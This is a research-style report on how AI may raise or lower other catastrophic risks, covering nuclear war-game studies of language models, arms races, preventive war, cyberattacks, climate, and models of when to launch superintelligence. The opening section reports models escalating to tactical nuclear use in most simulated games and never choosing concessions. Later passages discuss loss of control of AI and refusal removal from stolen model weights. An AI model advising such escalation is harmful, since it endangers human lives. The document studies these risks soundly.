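If leaders take advice from AI, the risk of nuclear war depends partly on what it advises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival. Each turn, both players simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from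 surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which did not have to be true.

Players used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against military forces, in 95% of games. They threatened strategic strikes, which could destroy the enemy's homeland, in 76%. (King's College London's own summary, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, gives 95% as the share of scenarios with nuclear threats, but in Payne's paper it is the share with nuclear use.) Full strategic war happened only three times. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

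| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | Full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In both of GPT-5.2's cases of all-out war, the model had chosen a severe but lesser action. The simulation sometimes replaced a player's move with a more escalatory one to represent accidents, and this turned both choices into all-out war. Such accidents happened in 86% of games, so the number of wars depends partly on how common Payne made accidents.

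Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves, and no player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most accommodating choice anyone made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of moves.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

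Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, found far less nuclear use with a different method. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models recommended one action for each scenario from a fixed list. The team varied the country and the wording, asked every version five times and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers to the escalation scenarios. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% of those answers depending on the model.

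Part of the contrast comes from what the two studies count. Jensen and colleagues report a rate per answer and Payne a rate per game, and an average game contained about 31 decisions (329 turns with two players, spread over 21 games). If players chose nuclear use 2% of the time, and each decision were independent, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

The rest of the gap probably reflects how the two studies were designed. Payne's players could lose territory, were warned in some scenarios that their opportunity might not come again, and faced opponents who retaliated. Jensen and colleagues asked isolated questions, with no opponent and nothing to win.

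The answers to those questions were also unstable. All five runs agreed for only 43% of escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines. The language a model reasons in also seems to matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

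Simulations like these can show how a model's advice might influence a discussion, and the instability of the models' answers is enough reason for a government to distrust any single one. They can't give the probability of a war, because the models have no fear of dying, they aren't making the real decision, and neither study had people face the same choices for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US-China war game, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. A more informative experiment would resemble the biology trials, giving AI advice to some human teams and not others. Jensen and colleagues list the effect of models on human decisions among the questions for future research.

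### Fear of a disarming strike

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. If one side could locate all of the other's missiles, it might hope to destroy them before they were launched. The vulnerable side would then have a reason to fire at the first sign of danger, and its rival, expecting this, would have a reason to strike even sooner.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how AI might weaken nuclear deterrence by threatening a country's ability to retaliate. AI-based intelligence work could reveal the positions of submarines and missiles, and fast autonomous weapons could attack command centres or the nuclear weapons themselves. A missile defence that let nothing through would have the same effect.

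Fearon disputes that deterrence is so fragile. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could thwart such attacks and that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues add that AI might make some nuclear weapons harder to destroy.

The arithmetic of a disarming strike supports Fearon's argument. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each launcher, independently of the others. Against ten launchers, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Against a hundred, it is about 0.6%, and a single surviving launcher could destroy a city. The calculation is less reassuring if the chances are not independent, because a new way of detecting submarines could expose a whole fleet at once.

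Countermeasures might preserve the ability to retaliate without removing the fear of losing it. Both papers warn that even a false belief in the threat could be enough to put nuclear forces on a hair trigger. Countermeasures reassure a government only if it trusts them, and it can't test them against an AI system that its rival keeps secret.

### Arms racing and preventive war

In earlier arms races, a country could trail its rival and still defend itself. AI Frontiers gives the example of Germany, which launched 17 capital ships between 1908 and 1912 to Britain's 29 and still threatened the Royal Navy. Today, China deters the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700. Leaders seem to think of AI differently, as a contest in which second place means total loss. Each side then spends more, which makes the other feel less safe. Garcia warns that the competition may lead militaries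 to deploy systems before testing them enough.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the incentive to race as a game between two states. If neither races, each gets a payoff of 3. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0, and if both race, each gets 2. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 to account for the added dangers, which include nuclear instability. Racing is still the better choice, because a state that lets its rival race alone gets 0. Holding back would be better only if a mutual race were worth less than 0. They acknowledge that the risks could be worse than a rival's victory, and they put most of their hope in agreements that would make the rival less likely to race.

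A state that is losing an AI race could also be tempted to attack before its rival wins. In the bargaining example, each state expected 30 from a war at even odds. Suppose one of them is about to gain an AI lead that would cut the other's chance of victory to 10%. A later war would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 to the weaker state, so its rival could demand everything. The weaker state would do better to fight now, for an expected 30, unless its rival can credibly promise to leave it at least that much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war particularly plausible when nobody can make such a promise.

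If nuclear weapons raise each side's losses in a war from 20 to 60, fighting now is worth −10, and even giving up everything is better. The United States and China, the leading countries in AI, both have nuclear weapons, which is one reason Rendall and colleagues doubt that either would attack the other over AI. They add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme.

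But they don't rule out a preventive war. In the Cuban missile crisis the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war, and a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves. Taiwan adds to the danger, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its disputed status already raises fears of a war between the United States and China.

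The motive for such a war depends on how decisive leaders expect an AI lead to be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that a state would need a large lead to dominate its rivals and would struggle to keep one, partly because foreign spies could steal its models. Leaders who believed this would have less reason to attack, but those who overestimated AI could start a war over an advantage that would never have appeared.

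### The triple-risk argument

Rendall and colleagues combine these dangers in an argument against racing to superintelligence. A country that races may lose. The race may also provoke a war by encouraging automation and making each side unsure of the balance of power and afraid that it is shifting. Even the winner may lose control of its own system, because racing leaves less time and money for safety research and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on it. They think this last danger could be far worse than the others, since it could mean human extinction.

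Losing the AI race would harm one country, and a funder concerned with global catastrophe would count that harm only to the extent that the winner abused its power. Nuclear war and loss of control of AI are global dangers, and a race makes both more likely. Slowing the race could therefore reduce both risks, while a better early-warning system would mainly reduce the risk of war.

Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the danger of losing control, arguing in 2024 that the United States should race. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make its systems safe, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan makes two doubtful assumptions: that China would not start a preventive war as the United States pulled ahead, and that the US government would use its lead for safety.

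Fearon also doubts the idea of superintelligence itself, asking how anyone can usefully define something people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a danger may be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

They also see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they fear that American talk of a race could provoke one. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a programme that a government would have reasons to hide. But their proposal that countries share methods for keeping advanced AI under control doesn't depend on China's intentions, since no state benefits when a rival loses control of advanced AI. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

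### How AI could lower the risk

AI could also make some wars less likely. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced systems could help monitor arms-control agreements and may be less prone than people to the emotions and mental shortcuts that cause misperception. AI might also let states make binding commitments. In the bargaining example, a binding promise from the rising state would remove the other state's reason to attack.

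An AI system that finds mobile missile launchers to count them for a treaty also reveals where they are. A government that fears a disarming strike may refuse monitoring that would help its rival aim, so monitoring may work best between states that are already confident their weapons would survive one.

Better warning also involves a trade-off, because AI may reduce false alarms but make leaders more likely to act on those that remain. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has ten serious false alarms in a decade and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a launch. The chance of an accidental launch is then about 1% per decade. If AI halves the number of false alarms and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 0.5%. But if trust in the new system also makes leaders three times as likely to launch in response to an alarm, the chance rises to 1.5%, higher than it was without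 AI. Leaders are more likely to keep the benefit if they use the time saved by faster analysis to check the alarm.

### The missing estimate

Forecasters have estimated the chance of nuclear war, but they do not appear to have published an estimate of how AI progress would change it. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 110 experts and 41 generalist forecasters with strong records estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among generalist forecasters, according to the PR Newswire announcement, *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* The Belfer Center's description of the survey mentions questions about specific geopolitical developments and policies, but neither figure is conditional on AI progress.

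The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) is the nearest thing to a forecast of AI's effect on nuclear risk. The institute worked with professional forecasters from Metaculus to predict whether particular confidence-building measures (steps that states take to reassure one another) would succeed. Such forecasts could help a funder choose between diplomatic projects, but they don't estimate how much a given advance in AI would change the probability of war.

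This interaction therefore has no estimate comparable to the fivefold multiplier from the biological survey. Even if the multiplier were known, the added risk would be in dispute because experts and generalists disagree about the baseline. If AI raised the risk of nuclear catastrophe by half, it would add 2.5 percentage points to the experts' figure but only 0.5 to the generalists'. The participants also already knew that AI was advancing, so their figures may include part of its effect, and multiplying them would count that part twice.

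Researchers could narrow the gap by copying the design of the biological survey. They would ask the same people to estimate the risk of nuclear war with and without specific developments, such as a state learning to track most of a rival's submarines. The answers would still be judgements, but they would let a funder compare a project on nuclear warning times with one on DNA screening.

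## Which other catastrophic risks does AI raise or lower?

A cyberattack would probably kill far fewer people directly than a nuclear war or a severe epidemic, but it can disable the power grids, hospitals and communications networks that people need in every other emergency. This makes it a risk factor in Ord's sense. AI helps people carry out cyberattacks and helps others stop them. AI also affects climate change, though probably by less. The boldest claim about AI and other risks is that a superintelligence that stayed under control might remove most other dangers, in which case delaying it would leave people exposed to them for longer.

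### How a cyberattack spreads harm

Hackers have already disrupted essential services without AI. In December 2015 they cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, and in 2017 the WannaCry ransomware forced hospitals in England to cancel thousands of appointments. Engineers restored both services, and neither attack came near a global catastrophe. Projections of far worse harm assume an attack that lasts much longer, hits many countries at once, or coincides with another disaster.

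The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* warns that even a limited incident can cascade through connected systems and make governments more likely to misread each other in a crisis. The Federation's *Converging Risks* points out that AI systems need steady power and fast connections, so an attack on the grid could also knock out the AI that a military uses to interpret intelligence. A health agency that relied on AI to detect outbreaks would have the same weakness.

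How much this adds to catastrophic risk depends on timing. Suppose, for illustration, that a severe epidemic has a 10% chance of becoming a global catastrophe if hospitals and networks work, and a 20% chance if a cyberattack has disabled them. If such attacks coincided with 1% of severe epidemics by accident, the overall chance would be

0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 20% = 10.1%

This pattern underlies Ord's doubts about double catastrophes. But a hostile state or group can choose when to launch a cyberattack, and might wait until its target was already struggling. If attackers struck during half of all severe epidemics, the figure would be 15%.

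### AI in attack and defence

Evidence about AI and hacking goes out of date quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* came out in 2026, but it reports on a roundtable of about 50 experts held in July 2025. The experts said attackers' use of AI was incremental and mostly improved familiar techniques. Criminals and state-backed hackers still relied on deceptive messages, stolen passwords and known software flaws because those methods worked and paid well.

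Participants did not expect this to last. By then, AI agents could succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person about an hour, and the published report notes that this ability had kept improving rapidly since the meeting. In its 2026 guide for policymakers, the Federation of American Scientists says AI speeds up the steps of an attack, from scouting a target to writing code that exploits a flaw, although fully autonomous operations remained limited. The "incremental" attacks of mid-2025 are therefore no guide to what later systems can do.

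The experts were fairly hopeful about defence against technical attacks. They expected AI to help defenders find and repair flaws faster than attackers could exploit them, which would push attackers towards impersonation and faked audio or video. The obstacles for defenders are mostly organisational. Security staff already receive more alerts than they can handle, and new tools are expensive to integrate and must satisfy regulators. Knowing about a flaw doesn't protect a power company until it installs the repair, so helping hospitals and utilities install repairs may reduce more risk than another tool for finding flaws.

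Cyberattacks can also undo safeguards against other dangers. Roundtable participants worried that thieves could steal the weights of advanced models, because security at many AI companies was closer to a start-up's than to a nationally sensitive programme's. A thief who has the weights can remove a model's refusals, including refusals to help make pathogens, so better security at AI companies also protects against epidemics.

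Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the spread of capable AI hackers would make it easier for rogue groups to cause a catastrophe. They also propose that states could deter one another from aggressive bids for dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage any such project. This threat might slow a dangerous race, but it could also start a conflict if a government mistook an ordinary intrusion for the first move in a war. These are arguments about incentives, and there appears to be no estimate for cyberattacks comparable to the fivefold figure for epidemics.

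### Climate and energy

AI data centres use a lot of electricity, some of it from fossil fuels. AI may also speed up research on batteries and other clean technology, help operators run power grids more efficiently, and improve forecasts of storms and floods.

AI's warming and cooling effects on the climate both look too small to change the ranking of catastrophic risks. Ord guessed that moderate warming adds roughly one percentage point of existential risk. If AI's electricity use increased total warming by 2% and this risk rose in proportion, it would add 0.02 points. If AI-designed technology cut warming by 10%, it would remove 0.1 points. Someone who thinks the indirect effects of climate change are ten times larger would get 0.2 and 1.0, and the benefit would then be worth a funder's attention. Better storm forecasts save lives, but they hardly change the chance of a worldwide disaster.

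### State risks and step risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, so it accumulates over time. For example, every year that countries keep large nuclear arsenals brings another chance of nuclear war. People run a step risk once, when they make a transition such as launching the first superintelligence. Ord calls this a transition risk.

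*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives an example from climate policy. Artificially cooling the planet might permanently reduce the danger from warming, but it could cause its own catastrophe if engineers botched it. Waiting gives them time to make the project safer but leaves the planet exposed to warming in the meantime.

The case for delaying AI is strong if state risks are small. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to the book, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. This was a large part of why he did not welcome faster progress in computer hardware.

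Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, stress that stagnation is not safe once any dangerous technology exists. Growth can bring protective technology sooner, and it makes societies richer and therefore more willing to pay for safety. In a 2024 version, they also say that faster progress shortens the time people spend at each level of technology. For example, if the world faced a 0.2% annual risk until it reached a safe level 50 years away, the total risk would be 9.5%. Reaching that level in 25 years would reduce the total to 4.9%.

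Step risks do not shrink this way. The commentary *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026) quotes a passage explaining that running a dangerous experiment sooner does not change its total risk, but that faster growth raises this risk if the danger increases more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. Advanced AI may well fit this case, because a hurried developer has less time for safety research.

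### A ten-year delay

Suppose that dangers other than AI have a 0.2% chance per year of ending humanity's prospects, and that a safe superintelligence would remove all of them. The exposure added by waiting ten years is

1 − 0.998¹⁰ ≈ 2.0%

Let p₀ be the risk from launching the superintelligence now and p₁ the risk from launching it in ten years. The delay improves humanity's chances if

0.98 × (1 − p₁) > 1 − p₀

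How much a ten-year delay would have to achieve depends heavily on the starting AI risk. Ord's conditional risk of losing control was 20%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. The table shows what the delay would have to achieve at each of these levels, and at 2%. The last column gives the share of the AI risk that safety work would have to remove each year.

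| AI risk if launched now | AI risk in ten years at which the delay breaks even | Reduction needed (percentage points) | Safety progress needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02% | 2.0 | 37% |
| 20% (Ord) | 18.4% | 1.6 | 0.8% |
| 50% (Irving) | 49.0% | 1.0 | 0.2% |

The reduction in AI risk needed to justify a delay shrinks as the AI risk grows, because the other dangers make things worse only in futures where AI would have gone well. Anyone as worried as Ord or Irving should prefer the delay even if safety research is slow, while someone who puts the risk at 2% should prefer to launch unless safety research is extraordinarily fast.

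The 0.2% figure is open to dispute. Ord puts the total risk for the century at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI. That leaves roughly 7% for everything else, or about 0.08% a year, so a ten-year delay would add only 0.8 percentage points of risk. But existing AI systems would stay in use during the delay. If they raised the annual risk from other causes to 0.5%, by helping people start epidemics or by unsettling nuclear powers, the delay would add 4.9 points.

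The example also assumes that superintelligence removes every other danger. If it only halved them, half would remain even after an immediate launch, so delay would add about one point of risk instead of two. People cannot leave some problems to superintelligence, such as an epidemic that starts before it exists. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask which challenges people can leave to an aligned superintelligence (one that reliably does what people intend), and highlight those that arise early and those where the chance to act closes early.

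Finally, researchers have to be able to use the ten years. The AI risk might not fall if development continued in secret, or if faster chips piled up and made the eventual launch more abrupt.

### When to stop waiting

Binder's model turns the same comparison into a rule: launch when the gain in safety from waiting another year no longer exceeds the risk from other causes in that year. If the other causes carry a constant annual risk λ, and safety work reduces the AI risk at a constant rate r, the highest AI risk worth accepting is

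p* = λ / (λ + r)

With λ at 0.1% and r at 10%, p* is about 1%, so humanity should wait until the AI risk has fallen to that level. But if λ never falls to zero, humanity should eventually launch, however dangerous the system was at the start, because waiting forever under a constant risk makes catastrophe certain.

A government concerned with its own survival may use a larger λ than humanity should. If its λ is a 1% annual chance of destruction, it would launch once the AI risk fell below about 9%. A new safety technique that cut the AI risk from 12% to 8% could therefore lead that government to launch while humanity would still gain from waiting. Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

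### Bostrom's argument for speed

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. The disease is mostly ordinary ageing and illness. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average, and models this as a 2.5% annual risk of death. That is more than twelve times the 0.2% in the delay example. A successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life whenever the risk x of killing everyone satisfied

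(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

People can also wait for safety work, and Bostrom derives the best launch date from the same quantities. If m₀ is the annual death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after it, and r the rate at which safety work lowers the AI risk, the best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the formula puts the launch at about nine years, when the risk is 19%. Binder's rule, using the same AI figures and a 0.2% annual risk from other causes, puts it at about 31 years, when the risk is 1.9%. Most of the added haste therefore comes from counting the ordinary deaths that occur during the wait. Someone could accept all of Bostrom's assumptions about AI and still favour a far longer delay.

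Some results also depend heavily on the discount rate. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, launching at once is best if people discount future years of life by 1.5% a year, but never launching is best if they discount them by 3%.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once developers have the finished system to study, then slows as they solve the easier problems. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The paper does not endorse particular policies, and it lists ways a badly run pause could backfire, such as moving development to less careful countries or into secret military programmes.

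### Replies to Bostrom

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to make their interests central to the study of existential risk. An extinction that took 40 years of life from each person alive today would also prevent all later generations from being born. Haggstrom adds that most people would refuse a large chance of universal death in exchange for a very long life, and that nobody should take that gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

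In the online debate under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on remote chances of immortality. Another complained that the paper leaves out futures worse than death, such as one where a few powerful people use an obedient AI to dominate everyone else. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that the paper works out what one moral view implies, and that this view should count for something without settling the question.

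According to one of those replies, a large nuclear war or an engineered pandemic also counts against waiting, even if humanity would eventually recover, but the same moral view would favour a much slower pace if people could become safe both individually and collectively. Bostrom warns that AI systems just short of superintelligence could spread biological weapons or trigger a major war, and in the model such dangers shorten the best pause. Protection against them makes waiting safer. In the ten-year example, work that halved the annual risk from other causes would cut the risk added by the delay from two percentage points to one.

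## How would war, a pandemic or collapse change the risk from AI?

The calculations about delay treated other dangers only as ways humanity's prospects could end. Most wars and pandemics would leave survivors, who would still have to deal with advanced AI, perhaps later and under weaker governments. The overall effect on the risk from AI is disputed, because the same disaster could both slow AI development and make people less careful about it.

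### How a disaster could delay AI

Advanced AI requires a lot of money, electricity, and chips that only a few factories can make. A war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply even if it killed relatively few people. A pandemic might keep factory staff at home, and a worldwide depression would leave investors with less to spend.

A global collapse could stop AI development for much longer. In the interview by Wiblin and colleagues, Wiblin imagined a damaged planet that could support only a billion people. He suspected that they might have too few researchers and factories to make microprocessors, and might never get past that point. Ord replied that they should at least reach the level the world had when it last held a billion people. He expected them to go further, since they would have plenty of time and would still know how modern technologies work. If he is right, a collapse would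 only delay advanced AI.

Postponing AI lowers the risk in a given century but not necessarily the total risk. Ord's 10% estimate combines the chance that people create AI more intelligent than humanity with the chance that they lose control of it if they do. The table uses invented figures to show how three disasters could change these two chances.

| Case | Chance of such AI this century | Conditional risk of losing control | Risk from AI this century |
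|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster (Ord) | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| War destroys the chip supply, but governments stay cautious | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| War speeds up military AI | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Collapse, then slow recovery under weak governments | 10% | 30% | 3% |

AI risk this century is lowest in the collapse case. But if later generations build the same technology, they face a 30% chance of losing control instead of 20%. Over the long run, this conditional risk matters most, and extra time lowers it only if someone uses that time for safety work.

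Suppose that safety research removes a share r of the conditional risk each year, that the disaster gives researchers s extra years of normal work before the AI arrives, and that damage to institutions multiplies the risk by k. The disaster lowers the conditional risk if

k × (1 − r)^s < 1

With r at 2% and s at ten years, the disaster lowers the risk from AI as long as k is below about 1.22. But s counts years of actual research. If a war destroys chip factories and spares universities, s may be close to the full length of the delay. If a collapse closes the universities too, s is near zero, and any damage to institutions raises the risk. If governments respond to a war by hurrying AI development, s is negative. If the disaster strikes after developers have built dangerous systems, it is too late for a delay to help.

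### How a disaster could make AI more dangerous

Rivalry between powerful states can do some of this harm before any fighting starts. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives two Cold War examples. The world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972 but kept developing them for decades.

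Tension between countries also spoils cooperation on unrelated problems. In 2022, China pulled out of climate talks with the United States in protest over Taiwan, and Russia's delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the biological weapons treaty after the invasion of Ukraine. 80,000 Hours expects rivalry to hinder cooperation on AI too. These precedents make that plausible, but they don't show how much it would add to the risk.

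War gives governments stronger motives to take chances. A government that expects to lose may use an AI weapon that it would have rejected in peacetime, because defeat looks worse than a malfunction. A pandemic makes people ill but leaves data centres running, so hospitals, companies and armies that are short of staff may hand work to AI systems before anyone has tested them for it. The people who should supervise those systems may be ill too. A nuclear war would probably destroy many data centres and power stations, so a pandemic might raise the risk from AI more than a nuclear war with the same death toll.

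A war could also change who builds advanced AI. If it left one state far ahead of all others, that state would have less reason to hurry, which should lower the risk of losing control of AI. But nobody could restrain that state, and its leaders might use AI to make their rule permanent, which Ord would also count as an existential catastrophe. If several hostile powers survived, they might continue the AI race with less money for safety.

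Whether the added danger from a disaster outweighs the delay to AI depends largely on the disaster's size and location. 80,000 Hours thinks the next great-power war would probably cause fewer than a million casualties. A war of that size could end cooperation between the main AI powers while leaving most of their industry intact, so the added danger would probably outweigh the delay. A war over Taiwan is an exception, because even limited fighting there could halt chip production. The delay is most likely to outweigh the danger when a disaster comes early, destroys computing capacity that takes years to replace, and leaves governments able to cooperate afterwards.

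### Great-power war as a risk factor

Ord guesses that removing all chance of great-power war would cut existential risk by a tenth, or about 1.7 percentage points. His estimate includes the effects of tension as well as fighting, and he counts the Cold War as a "cold example" of such a war.

80,000 Hours puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. Great powers have fought about two such wars per century over the past 500 years, which suggests a 2% chance each year and 80% over the next 80 years. None has happened since the Second World War, perhaps because of nuclear deterrence, trade, democracy or international institutions. But even at the historical rate, there was a 20% chance of 80 years without one, so the peace since then is only weak evidence that the danger has fallen.

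These figures give a sense of how much a war would have to change the risk from AI to support Ord's estimate. Suppose that all 1.7 points come through AI. The AI risk would then be 8.3% in a world with no threat of war, instead of 10%. Suppose also that tension alone does no harm and that the chance of war is one in three. The AI risk after a war would have to be 13.3%:

2/3 × 8.3% + 1/3 × 13.3% ≈ 10%

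That is a 60% increase over the peaceful world. The increase would be smaller if tension also caused some of the added risk, or if part of the 1.7 points came through engineered pandemics or nuclear weapons. 80,000 Hours estimates that war has a 0.05% to 2% chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe in the next century. At 2%, war's direct effects could account for Ord's whole figure without any effect on AI, while at 0.05%, nearly all of it would come from indirect effects.

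Someone who expects war to delay AI safely would conclude that guaranteeing peace increases the risk from AI. If a war cut that risk to 5%, the average AI risk would be 7.2%, and guaranteeing peace would raise it to 8.3%. Even then, peace could reduce overall existential risk by removing other dangers, and it would prevent the deaths war causes directly.

### When a second disaster follows the first

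Ord's doubts about double catastrophes are less convincing if the first disaster triggers the second. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) works through an example from climate policy.

Governments could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If the spraying stopped, temperatures would rise by roughly 2°C per decade, ten times the current rate, until they reached the level they would have had without it. Any country that could resume the spraying would have a strong reason to do so. Baum and colleagues therefore consider disasters that would leave no country able to. They judge that neither the Second World War nor the First World War and the 1918 flu together would have been large enough, because the United States and other industrial countries kept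 their technological capacity. A worse pandemic or a large nuclear war might leave no country able to resume the spraying.

Many survivors would be farmers in isolated regions, working by hand as fuel and fertiliser ran out. They might manage in a stable climate, but in a rapidly warming one they might not know which crops to plant or might not have the right seeds. Baum and colleagues cannot rule out extinction, but describe their account as exploratory.

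They also derive a rule for deciding whether to spray at all. In simplified form, let c be the chance that climate change alone permanently destroys advanced civilisation, q the chance of a collapse that stops the spraying, and d the extra chance that civilisation never recovers because of the sudden warming. If spraying would otherwise work, it lowers the total risk only when

c > q × d

Ord's best guess for the existential risk from climate change this century is about 1 in 1,000. If c is 0.1% and q is 1%, spraying raises the total risk when d is above 10%. Governments might therefore have to accept severe harm from warming to avoid a small chance of something far worse. Baum and colleagues suggest that it might even be right not to develop the technology, because future leaders would find it hard to resist using it.

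Parker (2018) argues that a sudden warming of this kind is much less likely than people had assumed, and urges researchers to look beyond worst-case simulations. Baum and colleagues themselves propose spreading the equipment across many regions, which would reduce q.

AI could create a similar dependence if its safety required people to keep watching and correcting powerful systems. A disaster that removed the supervisors but left the systems running would end that protection when society was least able to cope. The systems would not cause a second disaster if they stopped working without their staff, so developers could reduce this risk by designing them to shut down when supervision stops.

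### When one disaster offsets another

Two disasters together may do less harm than the sum of their separate effects. For example, the cooling from a nuclear war could partly offset global warming. In *Anthropocene under dark skies*, Jehn examines a wider set of such combinations. Soot from burning cities could block sunlight for years, causing a nuclear winter. Jehn asks how survival would then depend on whether people had already crossed the planetary boundaries, the limits on environmental damage within which the Earth stays as habitable as it has been for the past 12,000 years.

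The answer differs between planetary boundaries. Healthy ecosystems are useful now and would help survivors. Too much nitrogen and phosphorus from fertiliser creates dead zones in the sea, but the surplus could feed crops for a time after a war cut off new supplies. Acidified oceans would add to the harm, because marine life already under strain would face another rapid change in water chemistry.

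The effect of warming is unclear. Warming of 2.1 to 3.9°C by 2100 would offset part of the roughly 9°C drop after an all-out nuclear war, but farmers would by then be growing crops suited to a warmer climate. Jehn adds that severe climate stress may make nuclear war more likely. These are qualitative judgements, and no study had modelled warming and nuclear winter together in detail.

How many people starved would also depend on what the survivors did. A later review, *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, concludes that rapid, large-scale action could prevent widespread famine. It also reports that even a smaller nuclear war would severely disrupt trade, and that there is a lack of research on what would make a successful response more likely. This gap also makes AI risk harder to forecast, because governments that managed to share food after a war would probably find it easier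 to agree on limits for AI.

### The case against relying on cascades

Sceptics object that the case for nuclear war as an existential risk often shifts when the evidence weakens it. It tends to begin with famine, which researchers can study with climate and crop models. If the models suggest that many people would survive, proponents turn to the collapse of civilisation, and then to the values of whoever builds AI afterwards. People can't check these later effects, so no finding counts against the conclusion. Sceptics add that other catastrophes have knock-on effects too, so having them is not enough to make nuclear war a priority.

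A funder who cares about who shapes AI could also try to influence that directly, for example by supporting legal limits on how governments use it. A dictatorship could use AI to entrench itself without a world war, and direct work would help in that case too. 80,000 Hours ranks great-power war among the most pressing problems, but says that working directly on AI, biological or nuclear risk may achieve more. It also points out that thousands of people already work on preventing war.

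Defenders of the indirect case reply that an effect can be large before anyone knows how to measure it. Ord gives nuclear winter as an example. Governments had nuclear weapons from 1945, but scientists did not identify nuclear winter until the early 1980s. Anyone who counted only the known mechanisms in 1960 would have left it out. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change comes mainly from the possibility of an undiscovered mechanism.

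Unknown effects could also be beneficial, so this reply is weak unless there is some reason to expect harm. There are fairly concrete reasons in the case of war. A war that ruined North America, Europe and the chip industry would change which governments built advanced AI, whether or not a nuclear winter followed. It might also lead states to use biological weapons just as hospitals and laboratories stopped working. Even if researchers can't measure the total effect, they can study parts of it, such as how long it takes to replace a chip factory or how past wars affected arms-control talks.

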